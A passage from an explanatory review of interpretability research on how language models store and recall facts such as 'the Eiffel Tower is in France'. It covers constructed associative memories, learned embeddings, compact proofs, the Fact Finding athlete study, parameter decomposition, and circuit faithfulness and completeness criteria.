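Trained MLPs need about one-twentieth as many weights as these constructed ones, but the number of weights grows at the same rate with the number of facts. In both kinds, ρ predicts the required MLP size with an R² above 0.97. Trained MLPs may therefore store facts the way the constructed ones do, but these similarities are weak evidence that training finds the same codes.

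*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports the same growth rate with a different design. Both input matrices are chosen at random, and the output matrix is a sum with one term per fact, much like the squared memory above. The growth of a trained MLP's capacity is therefore not enough alone to tell which design the MLP resembles.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP, including a trained one, can take the form of an associative memory. Choose a set of inputs x₁ to x_F and record the MLP's outputs y₁ to y_F. Then for any input z,

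MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

where K measures the similarity of two inputs after an adjustment for how the neurons' activations vary together. The formula holds exactly if the chosen inputs are varied enough. It seems to divide a trained MLP into one term per fact, which is what the weight-derivation standard would need.

However, the formula doesn't identify the facts. It holds for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, so we could leave out the Eiffel Tower, use thousands of other inputs and still get the MLP's exact output for the tower. Each yᵢ is also an output of the MLP, so if the tower is one of the chosen inputs, its term contains the output we wanted to explain.

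A derivation for the exact Eiffel Tower key is not enough if the MLP never receives exactly that key. In a transformer, attention delivers a slightly noisy version of it. Suppose our three-landmark memory receives (0.3, 1) for the Colosseum instead of (0, 1). The score changes from −0.4 to 0.14, and the answer from Italy to France. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained MLPs into a one-layer transformer and found that an MLP could fail there even if it gave the right answer for every exact key. The transformer's accuracy matched the MLP's accuracy on exact keys only when the right answer's score was well above the next best.

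### Facts stored in the embeddings

So far, the vectors for the landmarks have been fixed in advance, and the weights that read them have held the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let the model learn its embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token, and show that these can hold the facts instead.

Their setting has N subjects and R relations, and each relation links every subject to a different answer from a shared pool. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store all NR facts with embeddings of only 6R log N + 1 numbers and an MLP whose width also grows as R log N. The embedding for "Eiffel Tower" would have one block with a code for France, another with a code for Paris, and so on. The MLP contains nothing about the Eiffel Tower. When the relation is "in country", it passes on the first block and suppresses the rest.

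The small MLP reduces the number of weights that do the computing, but not the total space the facts take up. Each of the N subjects has its own embedding, so the embedding table contains more than 6NR log N numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar to that of earlier constructions.

They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Models with at least 128 numbers per embedding learned every fact, even with 16 relations, the most tested. When the embeddings were frozen at their random starting values, learning 16 relations required at least 512 numbers per embedding. In another experiment with eight relations, the smallest workable embedding grew with log N when the embeddings were trained, but roughly in proportion to N when they were frozen and the MLP's width was fixed.

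A linear map for each relation also recovered the right answer from a subject's trained embedding almost always, even for subjects not used to fit the map. It did no better than chance on the frozen embeddings, because those random vectors contain no information about the facts.

In the strongest test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained MLP, invented facts and calculated subject embeddings to match. Without further training, the model correctly answered a substantial share of questions about these facts. Because the MLP had never processed them, it must have learned a general way to select an attribute.

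Models with embeddings too small to hold all the facts also failed in the way the theory predicts. With 24 to 48 numbers per embedding, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, as if a model answered "Paris" when asked for the Eiffel Tower's country. Random guessing would produce such errors 0.37 percent of the time. Models with frozen embeddings made far fewer of these errors at similar accuracy.

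In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues describe almost the opposite experiment. They replaced the whole MLP in a one-layer transformer with one trained on different facts, and the model gave the new answers. But they had designed the transformer to store facts in the MLP. They removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention matrices so that these couldn't store facts.

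The location of a fact in these systems depends on what the designer allows to vary:

| Account | Vectors for subjects | Where the link to France is |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, attention only | Random and fixed | Attention matrices |
| Nichani and colleagues, with an MLP | Random and fixed | MLP |
| Huang and colleagues | At right angles | Dedicated MLP neurons |
| Dugan and colleagues | Given, almost any | MLP, mixed with other facts |
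| Ravfogel and colleagues | Chosen or learned | Subject's embedding |

All of these are proofs that a transformer or MLP *can* store facts in a certain way. To explain a particular model, a researcher would also have to show that its weights have the form the proof requires. The swap and the readouts are good evidence of this in the toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues, but their evidence from pretrained language models is only correlational. Most pretrained models also split "Eiffel Tower" into several tokens, so no single embedding could hold its attributes. Earlier layers would have to assemble a vector that holds them, and the weights of those layers could then contain the facts.

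### Running the model is already a derivation

Running the model also derives "France" from the weights, so the standard requires a simpler argument. The arithmetic of a single run (a forward pass), written out line by line, is an exact proof that this model gives this answer to this prompt, but it would look much the same if the answer were "Germany". Since one run is enough to prove one answer, most of the possible simplification comes from covering many prompts with one argument.

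Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this idea into a measurement. They use an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then record how tight the bound is and how much computation the proof takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading explanations obtained in other ways, using the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity.

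They tested it on 151 small transformers with one attention head and no MLP. Each model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The models do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one can run a model on all of them and compare.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
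|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that if a one-layer transformer without MLPs is right on certain simpler sequences made from the numbers in an input, it must also be right on that input. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

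The third proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by using the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. Gross and colleagues can't assume that whatever this account leaves out is harmless, so they give the unexplained parts the values that would hurt the model most. The models are right 99.9 percent of the time, so the gap between that and the proven 70.2 percent comes from what the proof fails to capture, not from mistakes by the models.

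The guarantees also depended on how well the account fitted each model. Some of the proofs approximate a table of attention scores using only its most important pattern. For proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be higher in models where this pattern was more dominant.

The main obstacle is that worst-case bounds on small errors add up. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. Approximating the product by one pattern causes little error. But if each matrix is approximated separately and the errors are assumed to combine in the worst possible way, the resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

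Later research supports the connection between understanding and proof but hasn't removed this obstacle. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on algebraic operations gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also describes a way to avoid writing each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers from one shared set of features. The proof follows the largest possible error, ε, from layer to layer:

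εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

Here Kₗ is the most that layer ℓ can magnify a difference in its input, and τₗ is the error that layer adds. If every layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by 1,024. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

### What compression could mean for a stored fact

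Stored facts pose a further problem because a proof that a memory holds N arbitrary facts has to include the list of facts in some form, and that list can't be shortened. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, by contrast, one rule, "output the largest number", covers all 17 million inputs.

Even in our two-weight memory, explaining an answer takes more computation than producing it. Looking up the Eiffel Tower takes two multiplications, while working out what each of the three stored facts contributes to the score takes six. The longer calculation is more informative because it shows that the Louvre supports the answer.

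A shorter argument might use only the largest overlap between different keys, which is 0.8. In the worst case, the two other landmarks would each subtract 0.8 from the Eiffel Tower's signal of 1, giving a score of −0.6. This argument therefore can't prove the answer, even though the memory gets it right with a score of 1.8. To make the proof work, we would have to add that the landmark most similar to the tower is also in France.

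A short argument can cover retrieval, though not the facts themselves. In the memory described by Huang and colleagues, the same comparison of 4 with at most 2 applies to every fact. In the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, one proof shows that the MLP always selects the right block, so the only step left for the Eiffel Tower is to read the code for France from the tower's embedding. This is probably as close as a derivation of an arbitrary fact can come to compression.

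When facts overlap in the weights, there is no such entry to read. The theorem by Nichani and colleagues covers all the facts in an overlapping memory at once, but only with high probability over the choice of random vectors. A particular memory could still fail, and the quickest way to rule that out may be to run that memory on every fact.

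## Can a fact be derived from the weights of a trained language model?

Nobody chose how a pretrained language model stores facts, so researchers have to work it out from weights that also serve many other purposes. In December 2023, a team at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of online posts about trying to do this for one narrow kind of fact, the sports that athletes play. Since 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, have been developing more general methods, which split a model's weights into parts with separate roles.

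### Reducing recall to five MLP layers

The DeepMind team studied Pythia-2.8B, the open model that Chughtai and colleagues also used. Each prompt gave an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a sentence to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model assigned a probability above 50 percent to the right sport (baseball, basketball or American football). They acknowledge that some of these answers may be lucky guesses.

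They chose athletes because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is usually enough to determine the sport, so the model has to combine the two. Similarly, "Tower" isn't enough to determine which country a landmark is in, because it appears in the names of landmarks in many countries.

The team then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones, starting with extraction, and checked how often the result still gave the right sport. A few attention heads at the end of the prompt directly raise the score of the right sport, and the most important is in layer 16. The team combined this head's weights with the model's vocabulary vectors for the three sports to get a linear formula for reading the sport from the vector at the athlete's name. The original model scores 100 percent because of how the team selected the athletes, and replacing the later layers with this formula reduced accuracy to 98 percent.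 Apart from a correction for average activations, the formula comes entirely from the weights, so this step largely meets the weight-derivation standard.

The team then looked for where the sport enters the vector at the name. By layer 6, the formula gave the right sport for about 90 percent of athletes. It also worked fairly well when the prompt contained only the name, so the model seems to look up the sport even without a question about it. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages also reduced accuracy only slightly. With both simplifications, accuracy was 85 percent at layer 6 and 94 percent at layer 15.

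For athletes with a one-token first name and a one-token surname, the first two layers mostly just add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6, which contain about 50,000 neurons, then turn this sum into a vector that indicates the sport. Google DeepMind reports that this reduced model is 86 percent accurate on a filtered set of athletes. To derive the sports from the weights, the team still had to explain how these five layers work.

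### Two hypotheses about the neurons

The layers can't find the sport by adding up separate evidence from the two names. Suppose that a score S does work this way and is positive for basketball players. Then

S(Michael Jordan) + S(Tim Duncan) = S(Michael Duncan) + S(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add the contributions of the same four names. Jordan and Duncan both played basketball, so the left side is positive. At least one of the invented players on the right must then have a positive score too, although nothing about them suggests basketball. To avoid this, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination of names.

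The team's simplest hypothesis was that single neurons combine the first and last names. For example, a neuron could compute max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The result is positive only when both names are present. Under this hypothesis, which they call single-step detokenization, many such neurons work in parallel, and each supplies all the facts the model stores about the athletes whose names activate it.

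If so, the five layers should not depend on one another's outputs. But when the team cut the connections between layers, performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut those from layer 2. They regard this result as fairly weak evidence against the idea, since later layers might rely on layer 2 only to transform the names in some fixed way.

The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model output correctly, then switched off the neurons one at a time. Different neurons generally mattered for different facts. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

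Another test measured how far a neuron's activation depends on the combination of names:

excess = A(Michael, Jordan) − A(Michael, other) − A(other, Jordan) + A(other, other)

Here A is the neuron's average activation for each pairing. The excess is 0 if the neuron only adds up evidence from the names, 1 if it is active only when both are present, and −1 if either name is enough to activate it fully. For neurons that directly affect the sport score, the team calculated how much of the excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear step. The median was about 23 percent, so most of the excess usually came from earlier layers. The team considers this strong evidence against the hypothesis, but warns that the experiment was complex and involved many subjective choices.

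Their second hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that early layers turn each full name into a vector almost at right angles to those for other names, so that the vector for Michael Jordan no longer resembles the one for Michael Smith. Under this hypothesis, later layers map these vectors to sports, much like the associative memories in the previous section. The name comes from hash functions in computing, which turn similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

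| Prediction of strict hash and lookup | Result |
|---|---|
| The sport can't be read from the hashing layers | Accuracy improves fairly smoothly, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5 |
| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | MLP outputs are larger for known names |
| Early layers break the additive structure of the names | Most MLP outputs are 60 to 70 percent of the way to losing it |

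The first two results rule out the strict version, but a weaker version could still be right. Even if a model started out with pure hashing, further training would probably make the vectors for known athletes more distinct and add some information about their sports.

The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that seems to take part in the lookup. Its activation is higher for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89 percent of the time. Fixing its output at the average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies existing baseball information, but it still distinguished baseball players fairly well after the team removed the directions involved in this. It also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in the heading "External Links", so "baseball neuron" is only an approximate description.

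To test whether this neuron uses information unique to each athlete, the team removed everything in an athlete's vector that could be built from the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still separated baseball players from the rest slightly better than chance. The team later realized that this result was ambiguous, because the procedure can leave some of a shared "baseball" direction behind if every baseball player's vector is that direction plus a lot of noise.

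The team concluded that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal". They had ruled out some simple accounts of the five layers, but found the weaker version of hash and lookup very hard to test. They recommended that researchers treat the early layers as a black box and study how later layers use the facts. Neel Nanda, who led the project, later called the results fairly negative and concluded that researchers should try other approaches, such as transcoders.

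### The lookup-table argument

In a later post, Google DeepMind argues that the failure is not very surprising, because looking up an arbitrary fact may involve no meaningful intermediate steps. It distinguishes microfeatures, which describe a single example or a few closely related ones (such as "is the Eiffel Tower"), from macrofeatures, which are more general and could help with new examples (such as "has a French-sounding name").

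A task is pure memorisation if knowing some answers doesn't help with the others, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing LeBron James's team does little to help work out another player's team. In such a task, no macrofeature available before the lookup can help the model find the answer, since otherwise the model could use it to generalise.

The states between input and answer can then represent only irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", or mixtures of microfeatures with no simpler description. A circuit explanation needs meaningful intermediate states that help determine the answer, and pure memorisation has none. The team concludes that the only such explanation available is the full list of inputs and outputs.

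Suppose a model adds the outputs of two neurons and answers "France" if the total is positive and "Italy" if it is negative.

| Landmark | Neuron A | Neuron B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 3 | −1 | 2 | France |
| Louvre | −1 | 2 | 1 | France |
| Colosseum | 1 | −3 | −2 | Italy |
| Leaning Tower | −2 | 1 | −1 | Italy |

Neuron A computes 3 × "is the Eiffel Tower" − 1 × "is the Louvre" + 1 × "is the Colosseum" − 2 × "is the Leaning Tower". This describes the neuron exactly for these four inputs. But its output is positive for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum and negative for the other two, and this grouping does not match their countries. Training simply produced numbers that add up to the right answers.

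A table like this doesn't meet the weight-derivation standard, because a researcher has to run the neurons on each landmark to fill it in.

### Objections to the argument

Recalling real facts is rarely pure memorisation. The team compares the intermediate case, memorisation with rules of thumb, to English plurals. Adding "s" usually works, but a speaker has to memorise exceptions such as "children". The athlete task also has rules of thumb, because some surnames make one sport more likely. Researchers could reasonably look for macrofeatures that carry out these rules, and the argument would apply only to the rest of the task.

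The Eiffel Tower fact may divide in a similar way. If the model retrieves "in Paris" before it computes the country, that feature, which many landmarks share, determines the answer. The step from Paris to France could then have an ordinary circuit explanation, while the link from the tower to Paris would remain arbitrary. Whether the argument applies to "France" therefore depends on which facts the model stores separately.

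Microfeatures can also be meaningful by themselves. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found for particular people and places in Qwen2.5-7B come close to representing single microfeatures. If the Eiffel Tower had such a neuron, researchers would still have to accept its link to "France" as arbitrary, but they might be able to find that link in the weights. The argument doesn't rule this out. Pythia's representations of athletes may be spread over many neurons only because that uses neurons more efficiently.

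The team also acknowledges that the model could organise the lookup in a structured way even if the intermediate states have no meaning. For instance, each neuron's output might predict the answer only weakly, but with errors unrelated to those of the other neurons, so that the sum of many outputs is reliable. In the constructed memories from the previous section, the intermediate vectors often mean nothing to a person, but knowing how the parts fit together is enough to prove that the answers are right. Such structure is hard to find in a trained model. For every hypothesis the team ruled out, many similar ones remained, and these were often harder to rule out.

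Another approach explains the answer through the training data. Influence functions estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's output. They might show that the model answers "France" mainly because of certain encyclopedia articles and travel guides. As the team notes, this explains why the model gives that answer but not how it produces it, so it would not meet any of the three standards.

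The argument gives a good reason not to expect a readable chain of features inside an arbitrary lookup, but it doesn't rule out other structure in the weights from which researchers could derive the answer. The experiments can't settle the question either, because they covered 1,500 facts of one kind in one model.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for components, lists of the same length, that add up to the original. The model should need only a few of these components to process each prompt. The method doesn't require researchers to guess how the model stores facts.

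Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They give the example of a model that has stored the fact "The sky is blue", and argue that a single component could implement the fact even if it involves neurons in many layers. Removing this component should change the output when the model uses the fact and make no difference otherwise. If the Eiffel Tower fact had a component like this, removing it would stop the model from answering "France" for the tower but not "Germany" for the Brandenburg Gate.

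Not every memory can be divided in this way. In the two-weight memory from the previous section, a component (a, b) that affects only the Eiffel Tower must contribute nothing for the Colosseum, whose key is (0, 1), so b = 0. It must also contribute nothing for the Louvre, whose key is (0.8, 0.6), so 0.8a + 0.6b = 0 and a = 0. The component is therefore zero and cannot affect the Eiffel Tower either. A language model has far more weights but also stores far more facts, so whether a fact has its own component is an open question.

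Braun and colleagues look for components that are faithful, minimal and simple. The components are faithful if they add up to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness usually required of a circuit, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. The components are minimal if each input needs as few of them as possible, and simple if each one involves as few layers and independent directions as possible. Together, these properties are meant to give the shortest description of the model's mechanisms.

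The method worked on small artificial networks but was impractical for larger ones. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on how many components the researchers allowed to be active at once. It also used gradients to estimate each component's importance, and these estimates are often unreliable.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by dividing each weight matrix into subcomponents that are rank-one, like the matrices ROME adds. A small trained network predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

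m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is the predicted importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, it may be removed completely, partly or not at all. Training pushes the importance values down while keeping the output close to the original, so a subcomponent should score highly only if the model needs it.

The two methods disagreed on an artificial network that had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The earlier method divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, while the new one found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because the researchers chose a poor value for the number of active components. Components can therefore satisfy a method's criteria fairly well and still misrepresent how the network works.

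### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition. It looks for four properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | All the components add up to the model's weights |
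| Minimality | Each input needs as few components as possible |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The important components still give the right output when any of the others are present |
| Simplicity | Each component does as little computation as possible |

Mechanistic faithfulness is the main addition. If one component pushes the answer towards "France" and another pushes it equally far towards "Germany", removing both leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes them together would class both as unimportant. But removing only one would change the output, so under the stricter requirement an explanation has to include both.

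Testing every combination would take far too long, so the method also searches for the most harmful ones. At each step, it adjusts how much of each supposedly unimportant subcomponent to remove, in the direction that does the most damage. It then trains the decomposition to withstand these removals.

The decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. With only those kept, the model predicted about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned.

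It was also vulnerable to longer attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models' predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps. If the original model were certain of "France", a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave it a probability of about 44 percent, and 40.2 would mean practically zero. Some combinations of subcomponents that the method classed as unimportant can therefore completely change the output.

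The decomposition gives researchers some ability to read the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They rewrote its output by hand so that the model would produce ":o" instead, without the optimization procedure that a ROME edit uses to find the new value. The edit worked, but they had picked a favourable case, and fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

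### From "princess" to "her"

The case study closest to factual recall uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents that matter for this prediction and traced the two strongest routes to it. One carries information about being female from "princess" to the next position, where the model makes its prediction. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

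Their most robust account of this prediction uses 150 subcomponents. When they searched without the adversarial test, they found only six, which correspond almost exactly to the two strongest routes.

| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with only these active | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" only when the rest of the model is absent. On their own, they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and they also work for "The lady lost". In the full model, other parts raise the probability of different words, and the six don't include whatever counteracts those parts. A researcher could similarly mistake a short path from the tower to "France" for a complete explanation, overlooking the components that suppress "Paris".

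The link between "princess" and "her" only loosely fits the definition of a stored fact. The prompt doesn't state the princess's gender, so the model must have learned it. But unlike a landmark's country, gender is a broad category that the model can apply to very many words. One subcomponent on the main route responds to many female names and other words associated with women, so it represents a macrofeature. Masculine pronouns also seem to be the default. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents they had found for "The prince lost", the model predicted "his".

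The arbitrary part of the association is that the word "princess" is female. The route begins at the word's embedding, and the decomposition didn't include the embeddings. The artificial models of Ravfogel and colleagues show that embeddings can hold facts, so the information may already have been in the embedding. If so, the case study explains how the model uses the association but not how its weights store it. The name "Eiffel Tower" has no single embedding that could hold a fact in this way.

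Bushnaq and colleagues say their explanations are incomplete. They define a full explanation as an algorithm that runs from input to output and is essentially equivalent to the network's own. Their graphs show how strongly each subcomponent influences the next, but not how one calculates its output from the others, so nobody could use a graph to work out the answer "her" without also running the original model.

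### When is a lookup table an explanation?

Bushnaq and colleagues use a lookup table as an example of a bad decomposition. It has a separate component for every prompt in the training data. The component for the Eiffel Tower prompt produces exactly the model's output for that prompt, and the decomposition counts it as important only there. One more component is added so that they all sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output and needs only one component at a time. But someone could construct it without looking inside the model, and it would reveal nothing about how the model works.

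The DeepMind team considers a lookup table the only circuit-style explanation that pure memorisation allows, while Bushnaq and colleagues regard their own lookup table as spurious. These positions are compatible because the DeepMind table describes a task that, by definition, has no general rule. The made-up components in Bushnaq and colleagues' table cover every prompt, including those that the model handles with general rules, so they split up mechanisms that many prompts share.

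The adversarial test can help show whether a table describes how the weights are really divided. In the made-up decomposition, adding the component for the Brandenburg Gate prompt while the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt would generally disrupt the answer. It would not do so in the memory by Huang and colleagues, where each fact has its own neurons and the table describes a real division. If facts overlap in the weights, a decomposition might have to keep many of them together in one component. It would then show where the facts are, but researchers would still have to explain how that component produces "France" for the Eiffel Tower.

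Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition should be. If the test is too strict, an attack can exploit small amounts of interference that are harmless in normal use, which is a particular problem for stored facts. Suppose a memory gives "France" a score of 1 for the Eiffel Tower, while 500 other facts each add 0.01 and another 500 each subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. An attack could remove the 500 that add, which would lower the score by 5 and change the answer. A strict test would therefore count many unrelated facts as part of the explanation for the Eiffel Tower. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only against changes that researchers might realistically make.

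They also suggest decomposing a model for a narrow set of prompts instead of all its training data. The athlete task would be a natural place to try this, though its five MLP layers have about 256 million weights, roughly nine times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues have decomposed so far. If individual athletes had components that survived reasonable attacks, researchers could read at least part of the lookup from the weights. If only large components shared by many athletes survived, the DeepMind team's pessimism about this model would seem more justified.

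## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality require?

When a researcher lists the components that produce "France", those components might not produce the answer by themselves, the list might omit others that also produce it, or it might include some that do nothing. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned these concerns into three measurable criteria called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Later researchers often use the same words for different measurements.

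### The three criteria

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", appears in the prompt, unlike "France", so the model doesn't need a stored fact. In their account, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They attribute this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

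A circuit C is scored by running the model with the output of every head outside C replaced by its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The score F(C) is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, averaged over many sentences. The full model M has F(M) = 3.56. C \ K is C with a set of components K removed.

A circuit is faithful if it scores about the same as the model:

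|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

It is complete if the circuit and the model still score about the same after losing the same components:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.

It is minimal if each component matters once some others are missing. For every component v in C, there must be a set K of other components in C such that

|F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Faithfulness is therefore the special case of completeness in which K is empty.

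The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so it achieved 87 percent of the model's score. For minimality, each head had a set K for which removing the head changed the score by at least 1 percent of F(M). This is a low bar, and the paper acknowledges that some heads contribute little.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The circuit failed this test, the most demanding one, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's full score.

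They had a practical reason to require more than faithfulness. When they removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5 percent, because other heads copied it instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that make the right name less likely, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. But it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, since even random subsets of its heads revealed large gaps.

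### Two paths to "France"

Suppose a model can get from "Eiffel Tower" to "France" through either of two sets of layers, path A and path B. Let F be the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Germany". F is 4 if at least one path is intact and 0 if neither is, and no other component affects it.

| Removed | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
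| B | – | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | – | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is faithful, since it and the model both score 4. But it is incomplete, because removing A breaks the circuit while leaving the model's answer intact.

The circuit {A, B} matches the model in every row, so it is complete. It is also minimal by Wang and colleagues' definition. When K = {B} is removed, the remaining circuit scores 4 with A and 0 without it, so A matters. The same argument works for B.

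However, many people would expect a minimal circuit to be irreducible, meaning that no part can be removed without losing the answer. By that definition {A, B} is not minimal, because either path can be removed while the other still produces the answer. No circuit in this example is faithful, complete and irreducible at once. A researcher who always looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore miss the backup.

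*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such cases in terms of logic gates. The two paths form an OR gate, where either input is enough. A circuit with only one of them is already as faithful as possible, so a faithfulness test can't reveal that the other is missing. An AND gate needs both inputs, while in an ADDER gate each input contributes independently. Leaving out an input of either gate lowers the score. For example, if A and B were inputs to an ADDER gate and each added 2 to the score, {A} would score 2 instead of 4. Chughtai and colleagues found mostly additive contributions in factual recall, so a faithfulness test should detect many missing heads there, but it could still miss a backup.

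The table above also fits two different models. In one, both paths write "France" on every run, and a later component limits their combined effect. In the other, path B stays inactive unless path A fails. Wang and colleagues' verbal description of a complete circuit, as one that contains all the nodes "used to perform the task", would seem to exclude an inactive path. Their formula includes that path because the formula compares results after components are removed. To tell the two models apart, a researcher would have to measure what B contributes when nothing has been removed.

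Whether an explanation should include an inactive path depends on the question. Path B plays no part in an ordinary run of the Eiffel Tower prompt, but a researcher needs it to explain why the model still answers "France" after losing path A.

### Alternative paths in real models

Hochman and colleagues looked for such paths in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. Their method combines two operations on the vectors at the subject's position.

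The first operation, "lock", stops the model from processing the subject any further after layer ℓ:

x(subject, ℓ + k) ← x(subject, ℓ) for every k > 0

If the model still answers "France", the layers up to ℓ performed all the necessary computation at that position. The search begins by finding the earliest layer for which this is true.

The other operation, "isolate", tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough. To test layers 4 and 8, for example, the experimenter makes three changes:

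- Layer 4 receives the initial embedding of "Eiffel Tower".
- Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
- The other layers before layer 8 receive the vectors from a run on a different subject, such as the Brandenburg Gate.

If the answer is still "France", it didn't depend on information about the Eiffel Tower from the skipped layers. The search starts from the embedding and, at each step, skips as many layers as it can while keeping the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the result a primary path. They then search again, but allow the path to end at any layer.

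| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean last layer of primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Cases with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the embedding as one step. Hochman and colleagues use "minimal" to mean irreducible, so a primary path and a longer alternative can both be minimal. For most of these facts, then, a path that passes their test resembles the circuit {A} in that it is enough to produce the answer but omits another way of producing it.

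Many facts probably have more than two paths. When Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one, at least one new combination worked for 35.4 percent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 percent in Qwen. Their search doesn't try every set of layers, so they regard their counts as a lower bound.

The resemblance to A and B is only approximate. An alternative path only has to differ from the primary one, so the two may share layers. The test also counts an answer as correct if it is the model's top prediction, even if its probability has fallen a lot.

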